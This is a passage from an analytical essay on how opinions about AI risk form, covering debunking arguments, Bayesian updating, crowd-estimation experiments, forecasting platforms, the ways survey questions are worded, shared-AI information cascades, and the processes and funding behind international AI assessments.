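Explanations like Pinker's and Alexander's are often part of a debunking argument. The first premise is that some process, such as group loyalty or financial interest, explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that this process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The conclusion is that the person's holding the belief is no evidence for it.

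People usually overstate the conclusion, which removes one piece of support for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the common shortcut of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly.

Bayes' rule gives the exact condition. After a person warns of a danger, a listener should update as follows:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it isn't).

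Suppose the listener starts at 10%. The other numbers are again invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who profits from warnings either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Someone with a weaker motive | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| Someone with no motive | 60% | 10% | 40% |

In the first row, the warning provides no evidence, so the listener's estimate stays at 10% rather than dropping to zero. In the second row, a motive weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. To debunk a belief completely, a critic must show that the person would have held it *just as readily* if it were false, and few critics in any camp try to do this.

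The same calculation applies to reassurance. An investor who would call AI safe whether or not it was gives a listener no reason to feel safer. A skeptic with a reputation for resisting panics may also have a motive, though nobody has shown that it is strong enough to determine what skeptics believe. If having any motive discredited a belief, all three camps would be discredited and no estimate would change.

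A better guide is whether people change their minds when the evidence changes. The pseudonymous blogger segyges says people concerned about AI risk haven't done so, writing that they believe in doom because it is "a compelling meme" and that their opinions have stayed the same while AI has changed. Alexander made a similar charge against Pinker. The evidence described earlier doesn't support a sweeping version of either charge. In the 2023 study, about half the participants on each side moved toward the other, though mostly by small amounts.

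A debunking argument matters only when a listener relies on someone's word. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptical talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", describes how someone asked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists understood the nuclear reactions fairly well and could settle the question by calculation, so it didn't matter who had raised the fear or why. Lawsen's point about the river crossings was similar. A skeptic might distrust an employee of a foundation that funds AI safety work, but anyone can check that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for extinction from AI, so people judge one another's credibility instead.

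### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

The most popular debunking argument against people worried about AI risk appeals to financial motives. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*), describes AI extinction as a story that the industry itself has imposed. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Johnston reports that accounts attacking safety advocates in September also told readers to follow the money.

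Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the theory that companies exaggerate the danger of AI. In these versions, companies do so to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out smaller rivals. He gives three arguments against all three versions.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics and over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. This is strong evidence against the theory that only people who profit are alarmed. Industry staff were also no more alarmed than academics in Field's small survey. However, academics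 can pick up an idea that companies promote. Alexander also overstates Hinton's independence, because Hinton left Google only in 2023, the year he began warning the public.

Some former employees also risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. Taking a risk like that is good evidence that someone is sincere, though they may still be mistaken.

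Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei's belief in the dangers of superintelligence predates Anthropic, which he helped found in 2021. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long recorded discussion of those dangers with Yudkowsky and others. Anthropic therefore cannot have caused the belief, but it could still influence how loudly its leaders express it, which policies they attach to it, and whether they would admit to changing their minds.

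The timing argument also applies to people Alexander disagrees with. He writes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried, and mentions in the same sentence that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded the company.

The third argument is that such a plot would be stupid. Telling customers and governments that a product may kill everyone is a risky way to sell it, but this is the weakest of the three arguments, because companies sometimes adopt stupid plans and a warning that frightens voters may still excite investors.

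Although money does not explain Amodei's belief in AI risk, social influence might. In 2013 he was discussing AI with some of the people who had done the most to spread worry about it, and he may have picked up the worry from them. Even then, his belief would be worthless as evidence only if he and they would have been equally worried in a world where AI was safe. In a 2017 interview, he described a fear that is easier to check than extinction, which was that AI developers would race one another and neglect safety. Several companies are now racing, though Amodei contributed to the race by starting one of them.

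## Collecting judgments so that they stay independent

To learn how much of a belief comes from other people, researchers have to record what each person thinks before they discuss the subject. Nobody can now find out, for example, what Dario Amodei would have thought about AI in 2013 if he had never discussed it with Yudkowsky. Several methods record judgments before discussion, and others limit or reveal how people influence each other afterward. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from questions with known answers.

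### First estimates in private

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle. The students estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for answers close to the truth. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

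When students could see each other's answers, the spread of estimates shrank sharply, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. The true figure tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

A simple identity shows who gained and who lost. If errors are squared, then

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates.

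If the spread of estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people start with estimates of 90, 130 and 170. They see their average, 130, and move toward it.

| | Estimates | Group average | Average individual error | Error of the average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90, 130, 170 | 130 | 1,967 | 900 | 1,067 |
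| Everyone moves 30% of the way | 102, 130, 158 | 130 | 1,423 | 900 | 523 |
| The lowest moves 10%, the highest 50% | 94, 130, 150 | 124.7 | 1,145 | 608 | 537 |

In the second row, the three people are more accurate on average than they were, but the group is not. A reader who sees only the final answers is worse off, because all three answers are now above the true figure and so close together that they seem to confirm one another.

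The third row shows that influence can also improve the group's answer. The person who started closest to the truth moves least, which pulls the average toward the truth. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. Participants answered estimation questions alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing those of their contacts in a network of 40. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one person was connected to everybody. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

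The average answer became more accurate in the networks without a dominant member. In the others, it moved toward the central person's answer and was as likely to get worse as to get better.

The shape of the network doesn't explain why the two experiments reached different conclusions, because the Zurich groups had no dominant member either. The results are also more similar than they seem. Lorenz and his colleagues saw the group's error fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average, but they had only 24 group answers for each condition, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. They also attributed the fall to the particular questions they had asked. A few students had guessed enormous numbers, so the displayed average was far too high and happened to pull the many low guesses up toward the truth.

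In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these. They found that the best network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few people make enormous errors, those errors dominate a simple average. A group then does better if one person has extra influence, since that person is unlikely to be one of the few. When there are no such errors, equal influence works better. However, they judged groups by their simple average, and anyone collecting the answers could avoid much of the problem by taking the median instead.

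AGI forecasting is closer to a centralized network, since respondents to the deference survey repeatedly named the same few people. Others gain by following those people if they are right, but a larger crowd of followers then adds little information. Having people record their own estimates privately before they see anyone else's preserves information that the crowd would otherwise lose.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. This makes sense if people resist influence because they know more. On AI risk, they may resist because their job, friends or reputation depend on their view, and there is no known answer that would show which explanation is right.

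Visible approval can also influence people's judgments. In a 2013 experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some new comments a single up-vote and others a single down-vote. The up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Readers largely corrected the down-votes. Forums where people argue about AI risk also display scores, so a popular post may owe part of its score to how its first few readers voted. Hiding scores for the first day would reduce this effect, but would also make it harder for readers to find good posts quickly.

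### Discussion with rules

People who only give private estimates can't learn from each other. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people exchange views without knowing who holds which. A coordinator collects answers by private questionnaire, sends everyone a summary, and asks them to answer again. The summary may contain individual estimates, an average or the arguments for each side. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior and to change one's mind without embarrassment.

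*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 study in which statistics and arguments each improved accuracy compared with no feedback. That earlier evidence made the Zurich result surprising.

Delphi can fail when a question has a wrong answer that most people find compelling. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which groups using a Delphi-like procedure easily got such questions wrong. Participants who began by admitting they weren't sure learned more from the others than those who began with a confident wrong answer. Each side in the dispute over AI risk suspects the other of falling for such an answer, either that a machine will do only what people tell it to or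 that a long story about catastrophe is likely because it is vivid. If either suspicion is correct, more rounds of feedback may only spread the mistake.

Estimate-discuss-estimate protocols replace the written summary with a conversation. People record an answer, talk, and then answer again in private. Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes the network experiment, reviews the evidence. In a 1973 study by David Gustafson and others, conversation improved accuracy and written feedback did not. But the people working alone had answered only once, so the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time. A 2018 study found that small groups that talked produced better estimates than large crowds of people who didn't. Participants said that hearing reasons, which they couldn't get from numbers alone, had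 mattered.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that studies of discussion disagree because researchers expected it to be always better or always worse than exchanging numerical estimates. Talkative and persuasive people gain influence in an open conversation, so it works like a network with someone at the center. A written exchange keeps influence more equal. Which is better would again depend on the first estimates, so a coordinator should look at those before choosing between them.

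The forecasting site Metaculus hides its community forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't pull later ones toward them. After that, anyone can copy the community forecast, and someone who always did so would do well on one of the site's main scores. Users can choose to keep the community forecast hidden from themselves. For a question that has been open for years, such as when AGI will arrive, the hidden period protects only the earliest forecasts from this influence.

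The community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. When forecasts are ranked from oldest to newest, the kth has a weight proportional to e^√k. With 400 forecasters, the newest 20 carry about 40% of the total weight. This weighting lets the forecast respond quickly to news, but it also lets a few people reacting to one another move it.

Adversarial collaboration, which the 2023 study of AI risk used, does the most to protect disagreement because participants don't have to reach a common answer. Delphi feedback, by contrast, tends to draw people toward the middle of the group's answers by showing them where it is. However, adversarial collaboration takes far more of each participant's time than a questionnaire, so it suits only small groups.

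### Saying whose number it is

Outside an organized study, people usually state a single number that blends their own judgment with what they have heard from others. Suppose five people independently form P(doom) estimates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. All five have also read the same prominent researcher, who says 30%, and they give that estimate as much weight as their own. They then report 16%, 17%, 18%, 19% and 20%.

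A reader who averages the five numbers gets 18% and is impressed by how closely they agree. But the reader has in effect counted the researcher's opinion five times, giving it half the weight in the average and each of the five people's own opinions only a tenth. Counting all six opinions once each gives 10%. Adding the researcher's 30% to the list as a sixth estimate raises the average to 20% without adding any new information.

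The five people could prevent this by each saying that half of their estimate comes from someone whose estimate is 30%. The reader could then recover the first person's own impression, since 2 × 16% − 30% = 2%, and do the same for the others. The reader might still give the researcher more weight than anyone else, but would do so knowingly.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggested ways for people to explain where their timelines come from. They could say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, that they follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. Clarke also advised listeners to ask people how they arrived at a date as well as what the date was.

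Reporting an independent impression is hard after hearing other people's estimates. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that when people adopt a better-informed person's estimate, they may discard the reasoning behind their own. Their accuracy may improve a little, but they no longer have an independent impression to report. Another forecaster usually states probabilities close to an independent impression, to avoid starting a cascade of deference, but finds it hard to separate that impression from a belief adjusted for others' views, because the impression itself came from talking to many people. Writing down a number before asking others helps, but it doesn't remove the influence of years of shared reading.

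The opinions of informed colleagues are evidence, so a person's best estimate takes them into account. People who report only their independent impressions leave that estimate out. Forecasters should report both, because someone making a decision needs the all-things-considered estimate, while someone combining many people's estimates needs the independent impressions.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly people in the AI debate shift their probability estimates toward a named person's. One reader of Clarke's post proposed a survey in which people give a probability, see someone else's, and then give another. The reader suggested comparing their second answers with the result of multiplying their own odds by the other person's. Under this rule, someone at 30% who hears 70% would move to 50%, because 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, which is even odds. The rule is correct only if both people began at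 even odds and have separate evidence. The survey could test whether people account for shared evidence by showing them the estimate of a second adviser who had read the same report as the first. Anyone who moved just as far the second time would be counting that report twice.

### Combining the answers

Even when estimates are honest and independent, the result depends on how they are combined. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of assaults was 9,272. The mean of the first estimates was 135,051 because a few students gave enormous numbers. The median was 4,000, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was 6,039. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's estimate only 21% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the average was closer 77% of the time.

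Estimates of AI risk vary just as widely. The table uses five invented estimates and includes the geometric mean of the odds, a common way to combine probabilities.

| Estimates of P(doom) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The highest rises to 95% | 24.2% | 5% | 7.1% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person and hardly at all on how confident the skeptics are. With the geometric mean, one extremely confident skeptic can cut the group's estimate by three-quarters. The median avoids both problems, but it ignores how far the other estimates are from the middle, which discards useful information if one of those people knows something the rest don't.

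Researchers can find out which method of combining estimates has worked best on questions whose answers are known. They can't do this for extinction, so an organizer who chooses the method after seeing the estimates can also choose the result. Announcing the method in advance and publishing every individual estimate would prevent that.

A fourth method tries to find cases in which the majority is wrong. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people what they think the answer is and how many others will agree. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people choose than the group predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes, but people on average predict that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes rather than the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no", which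 is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

The method works because people who know the answer is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. In the three researchers' tests, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

In AE Studio's survey, most of the alignment researchers wrongly thought that their community expected AGI within five years. "Not within five years" was therefore surprisingly popular, and the method would favor it. But pluralistic ignorance would produce the same gap between what people believe and what they think others believe. Harrisburg is surprisingly popular because some people know more, and nothing in the survey shows that the researchers with longer timelines knew more. Whether AGI arrives within the five years will be clear by spring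 2029, but the question of extinction has no such date, and both skeptics and concerned people could claim to be the informed minority who understand the crowd's mistake.

### What the respondents thought they were answering

A group can follow all of these methods and still produce a misleading figure if its members interpret the question differently. The first survey by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress than that.

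Critics said that calling this scenario "slow" would make people expect more progress than they otherwise would. A survey author replied that panelists were choosing only the scenario that would best match reality, so the slow scenario also covered any progress slower than it described. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching".

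The second flaw was easier to miss. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would *choose* "rapid" at the end of 2030. Suppose that someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, this person expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share they should expect is

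0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes 26% the best answer. Scoring by absolute error would have made 10% the best answer, because that is the share in the more likely case. Many people probably wrote 20%, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted reading the question as asking for a probability. Nobody can tell which of these quantities each respondent meant to give.

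After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and announcement. Both now describe 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question accurately, but the probabilities that the panelists would have given are still unknown.

The institute asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas the panel's votes can be counted and used to score forecasts. The format also lets a stubborn person report what sensible colleagues will conclude. But it asks people to think about their peers when a survey most needs their own views. The panel's later question about when its members will agree that AGI exists has the same weakness, since someone who expects AGI in 2035 followed by ten years of argument about it should answer 2045.

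One of the critics suggested asking people first for a plain probability and then for a forecast of the panel's vote. The institute could score only the forecast, but the difference between the two answers would show how much people trust the panel and help detect pluralistic ignorance.

Clearer questions take longer to read, and fewer people may finish the survey. A poll by CaML, a group that surveys alignment researchers and forum users, included the statement that benchmarks will become useless. A reader objected that it doesn't specify which benchmarks, or how useless. The reader's answers to such statements could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another respondent changed an answer considerably after reading a comment explaining what a question meant. Asking people to explain their answers helps, because the explanations often show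 how they understood the question.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Forecasters who never speak to each other can still share a source if they all consult the same AI model. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds this possibility to the cascade model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Some people still have a private signal, but the rest all have the same signal from one AI, and nobody knows which speakers used it.

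The shared signal has two opposite effects, which a small calculation can show. In the earlier example, every signal is right 70% of the time. If each person has an even chance of being an AI user, there is a 25% chance that Ann and Bob both are, in which case they always agree.

| | All signals private | Half the people use one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ann and Bob agree | 58% | 68.5% |
| Chance that they are right if they agree | 84.5% | 79.2% |

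When people consult the same AI, their answers agree more often, which speeds up herding. Agreement also becomes less persuasive, because a careful listener realizes that two matching answers may have come from the same AI. Wang calls these the echo-herding and echo-discount effects. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is and how many people use it.

If the AI is less accurate than people's own signals, its users start following the crowd before anyone else does, and its signal never becomes public. If more than half of people use the AI, it makes a wrong cascade more likely. If fewer do, the effect depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they toss a coin, a small number of AI users can make a wrong cascade less likely, because the others become more cautious about agreement and rely on their own signals for longer.

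If the AI is much more accurate than individuals, above 84.5% in this example, everyone eventually follows it. At some point an AI user either confirms the crowd's view or contradicts it, and a contradiction reveals the AI's signal. From then on the group is wrong exactly when the AI is wrong. An AI that is right 90% of the time would reduce the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% in the original example to 10%, but the private evidence of thousands of people would no longer affect the outcome.

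Between these two cases, a better AI can make the group more likely to settle on a wrong answer. When 10% of people use the AI, Wang finds two accuracy levels at which a slight improvement raises the chance of a wrong cascade by three or four percentage points. A more accurate AI moves public belief closer to the level at which people stop using their own evidence, so fewer independent opinions can correct that belief if it is wrong.

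Wang's model assumes that everyone gets the same answer from a single AI and knows how accurate and how widely used it is. Real users word their questions differently and choose among several AIs, which should make their answers less alike, but those AIs learned from much of the same text. Real listeners may also fail to discount agreement. The laboratory participants described earlier often counted the same information several times, and people who make that mistake would herd more without becoming more cautious.

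Direct evidence is still limited, but Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback loops between people and AI systems are already making views more alike. A chatbot's answer about AI risk may also draw on essays its user has already read, so the user may mistake a repeated argument for confirmation. Metaculus excludes bots from its community forecast by default, but it can't remove a chatbot's influence on a person's forecast. Clarke's rule would work here too if forecasters wrote down their own estimates before asking a chatbot, then reported which model they asked and what it answered.

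## Institutions that protect disagreement

A survey can keep people's judgments independent while they answer it, but their colleagues, employers and funders still influence which ideas they spend years on. Preserving a range of views over those years takes lasting arrangements, which can slow a community down or make its public message less clear.

### When hearing less helps a group

Scientists can abandon a good idea even if they share all their results honestly and reason correctly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave an example with four medical researchers in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Each researcher chooses between an old treatment and a new one, and only work on the new one produces evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall later used the same setup in their model of distrust.

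In the example, the new treatment is better. C and D test it because they think it probably is, but both have bad luck. Each gets a result that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After hearing both results | After seeing only their own results |
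|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone hears both results, all four people's confidence in the new treatment drops below 50%. Nobody tests it again, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D doesn't hear about C's result, D keeps testing, and better results can still correct the error. The group fails because its beliefs determine what evidence it collects, not because anyone conceals a signal, as Carol does in the information cascade.

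Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which everyone heard everyone else's results found the truth least often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher heard only from two neighbors, found it most often but took the longest. Among all possible six-person networks, four of the five most accurate would split in two if they lost any one link.

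Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the benefit depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. At those rates, the new treatment looks worse in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If it works 52.5% of the time, that happens in only about 5% of batches, and Rosenstock and her colleagues found no detectable advantage for a ring of ten researchers.

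The advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers, the ring always reached the truth and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies that would still let everyone hear all the results. Some researchers could keep testing an option that looks unpromising, or the whole group could demand more data before dropping it.

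### Does AI risk research fit the model?

Zollman's model fits the choice of research methods better than it fits forecasting. METR publishes its measurements of AI systems whatever anyone believes about timelines, so a forecaster who has dismissed short timelines still receives evidence about them. A method for aligning AI is more like the new treatment in the model, because if everyone gives up on it, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Most such methods have few people working on them, and early results are often ambiguous. Zollman's effect appears under these conditions.

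Late feedback is a bigger problem in AI research than in the model. In the model, researchers get noisy results, but the noise averages out over time. Nobody can yet test whether a method controls a superhuman AI, so real researchers test it on weaker systems. If those tests consistently mislead in the same direction, running more of them won't reveal the error, whether researchers share results in a ring or with everyone.

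The model also assumes that success rates never change. AI companies release new systems every few months, so a slow community might settle a question about systems that nobody uses anymore. But rapid change is also a reason for someone to retry methods that failed on earlier systems.

Rosenstock and colleagues cite another model in which some participants only want to sway the rest. Well-connected groups do better in that model, presumably because honest researchers can compare results. This could matter for research on the safety of AI products, since the companies that make them have an interest in defending them. The case for keeping AI researchers ignorant of one another's results is weak, but there is a better case for paying a few of them to persist with unfashionable methods.

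### What climate scientists gave up for consensus

Organizers of official scientific assessments have to decide how much disagreement to show. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The governments try to reach consensus, but one that still disagrees can ask to have its view recorded. The process is slow, but governments find it hard to disown a text they approved.

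An institution that emphasizes consensus can leave readers unaware of serious risks that experts disagree about. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists didn't understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but Michael Oppenheimer and other climate researchers objected that the emphasis on consensus had obscured the more extreme possibilities. In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching two meters could not be ruled out, so readers could see the possibility that some experts feared as well as the estimate that most accepted.

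Scientists agree on less about AI than about the climate, as Yoshua Bengio noted at a meeting covered in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. A rule that limits an assessment to what everyone accepts would therefore leave out more of what matters about AI than it does about the climate.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different rule for the United Nations, under which statements would pass by a two-thirds vote and dissenting opinions would appear in footnotes. On a 40-member panel, 27 members could approve a statement over the objections of the other 13. No single member could block a warning or a reassurance, but opponents of regulation, or of AI companies, could quote whichever footnotes suited them.

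### Two official assessments of AI

Bengio has a leading role in both of the main international assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its *Preliminary Report* in July. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

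The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which officials wrote for the first edition, sets out the first body's rules for handling disputes. The government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page last updated in July 2025, repeats the offer to record dissent.

| | International AI Safety Report | United Nations panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The UK government chose Bengio as chair, who appoints the writers and senior advisers. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate an advisory panel. | The General Assembly appointed 40 people recommended by the Secretary-General. |
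| Who reviews the text | Outside specialists, then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | The members themselves, with wider outside consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| Who settles disputes | The chair, if the advisory panel cannot agree | The members, who aim for "broad consensus" |
| What happens to dissent | Advisory panel members may have it noted in a footnote or appendix. | A general notice explains that members need not endorse every point. |

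The *International AI Safety Report* includes people who disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* together, contribute as a senior adviser and a writer respectively. Others are far more worried, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who is also a senior adviser. The first, interim edition openly set out expert disagreement about extreme risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically.

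But the 2024 rules allow dissenting footnotes only from the advisory panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organizations, and not from writers or senior advisers. The chair also has the final say over scope, and the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This avoids duplicating the UN panel's work, but many AI ethics researchers would have kept those subjects, and the change settles that dispute over priorities without recording it.

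The UN panel has a broader membership and a more political origin. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The General Assembly approved the final 40 by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest. The British representative urged the members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it.

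The panel's mandate requires it to document disagreement as well as consensus. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that the panel played down disagreement. The criticism is partly fair. The panel does report conflicting evidence, such as a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, compared with almost no effect in Denmark, and it acknowledges that economists' forecasts diverge. But readers can't tell from the notice about broad consensus whether two or twenty of the 40 members doubt the warning that AI may lead to catastrophe. One reason may be that the members had only about three months to write the report.

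Consensus wording can also hide a choice. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. In Salvaggio's view, the members took a political position by trying to be neutral. The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, went further and argued that the panel is redundant because other UN bodies already cover the subject.

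Treating the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other overcounts the evidence. Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir serve on both bodies. The UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* repeatedly and lists it twice among its references. Both assessments stress the same "evidence dilemma", that governments may have to act before good evidence arrives. If the two bodies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for the effective number of opinions gives 2 / 1.6, or 1.25 independent opinions.

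Both bodies could show more disagreement without giving up an agreed text. Before drafting begins, each member could privately estimate the probability of a few precisely defined events, and the published report could include every estimate without names. Readers would then know whether a cautious sentence reflects 40 people who are unsure or two confident groups who compromised.

### Who pays for the research

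Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has for years been the dominant philanthropic funder of AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who compiled an overview of the field's funding, estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and thought it was probably the world's largest funder of such work. In early 2025 it offered another $40 million for technical research. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic.

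Companies control much of the rest, including the systems that researchers need to study. The UN panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. It adds that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. METR could measure the pace of Anthropic's research only because the company gave it access.

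Critics of this arrangement argue that it narrows opinion even if no funder asks for a particular conclusion. People who share a funder's outlook are more likely to apply, to win grants and to stay in the field. Others may avoid a topic because they expect to need the same funder next year. The effect is hard to see from inside the field because people who left or never applied don't answer surveys of it.

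Suppose a careful funder wrongly rejects 30% of good research ideas. If it is the only funder, those ideas get no money and, as in Zollman's model, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. With three such funders judging independently, only 2.7% (0.3³) of good ideas get nothing. If all three ask the same advisers, the figure goes back toward 30%. Independence also wastes money, because if each funder wrongly accepts 30% of bad ideas, 66% of bad ideas find at least one backer.

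Safety funders have paid people to disagree with them. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 study in which skeptical forecasters debated concerned ones. That year it also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that could inform its views on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The six winners included an argument that investors in financial markets don't expect AGI soon and another that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their developers by default. The $40 million it offered in 2025 covered 21 research areas, so one funder can support many approaches.

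This is good evidence that the foundation doesn't simply buy agreement. But a prize doesn't give a skeptic a career, and the foundation still chose the questions and the judges. A stricter test would compare how often researchers who conclude that the risk is small and those who conclude that it is large get their grants renewed, for work of similar quality. The same test would suit technology investors who pay for research or commentary favorable to faster development.

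Funding can raise doubts about official assessments too. The UN panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. The critic in Tech Policy Press noted that the panel doesn't state the amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests, but added that this was not evidence of capture. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. Such ties are a reason for the panel to publish the declarations, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

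### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

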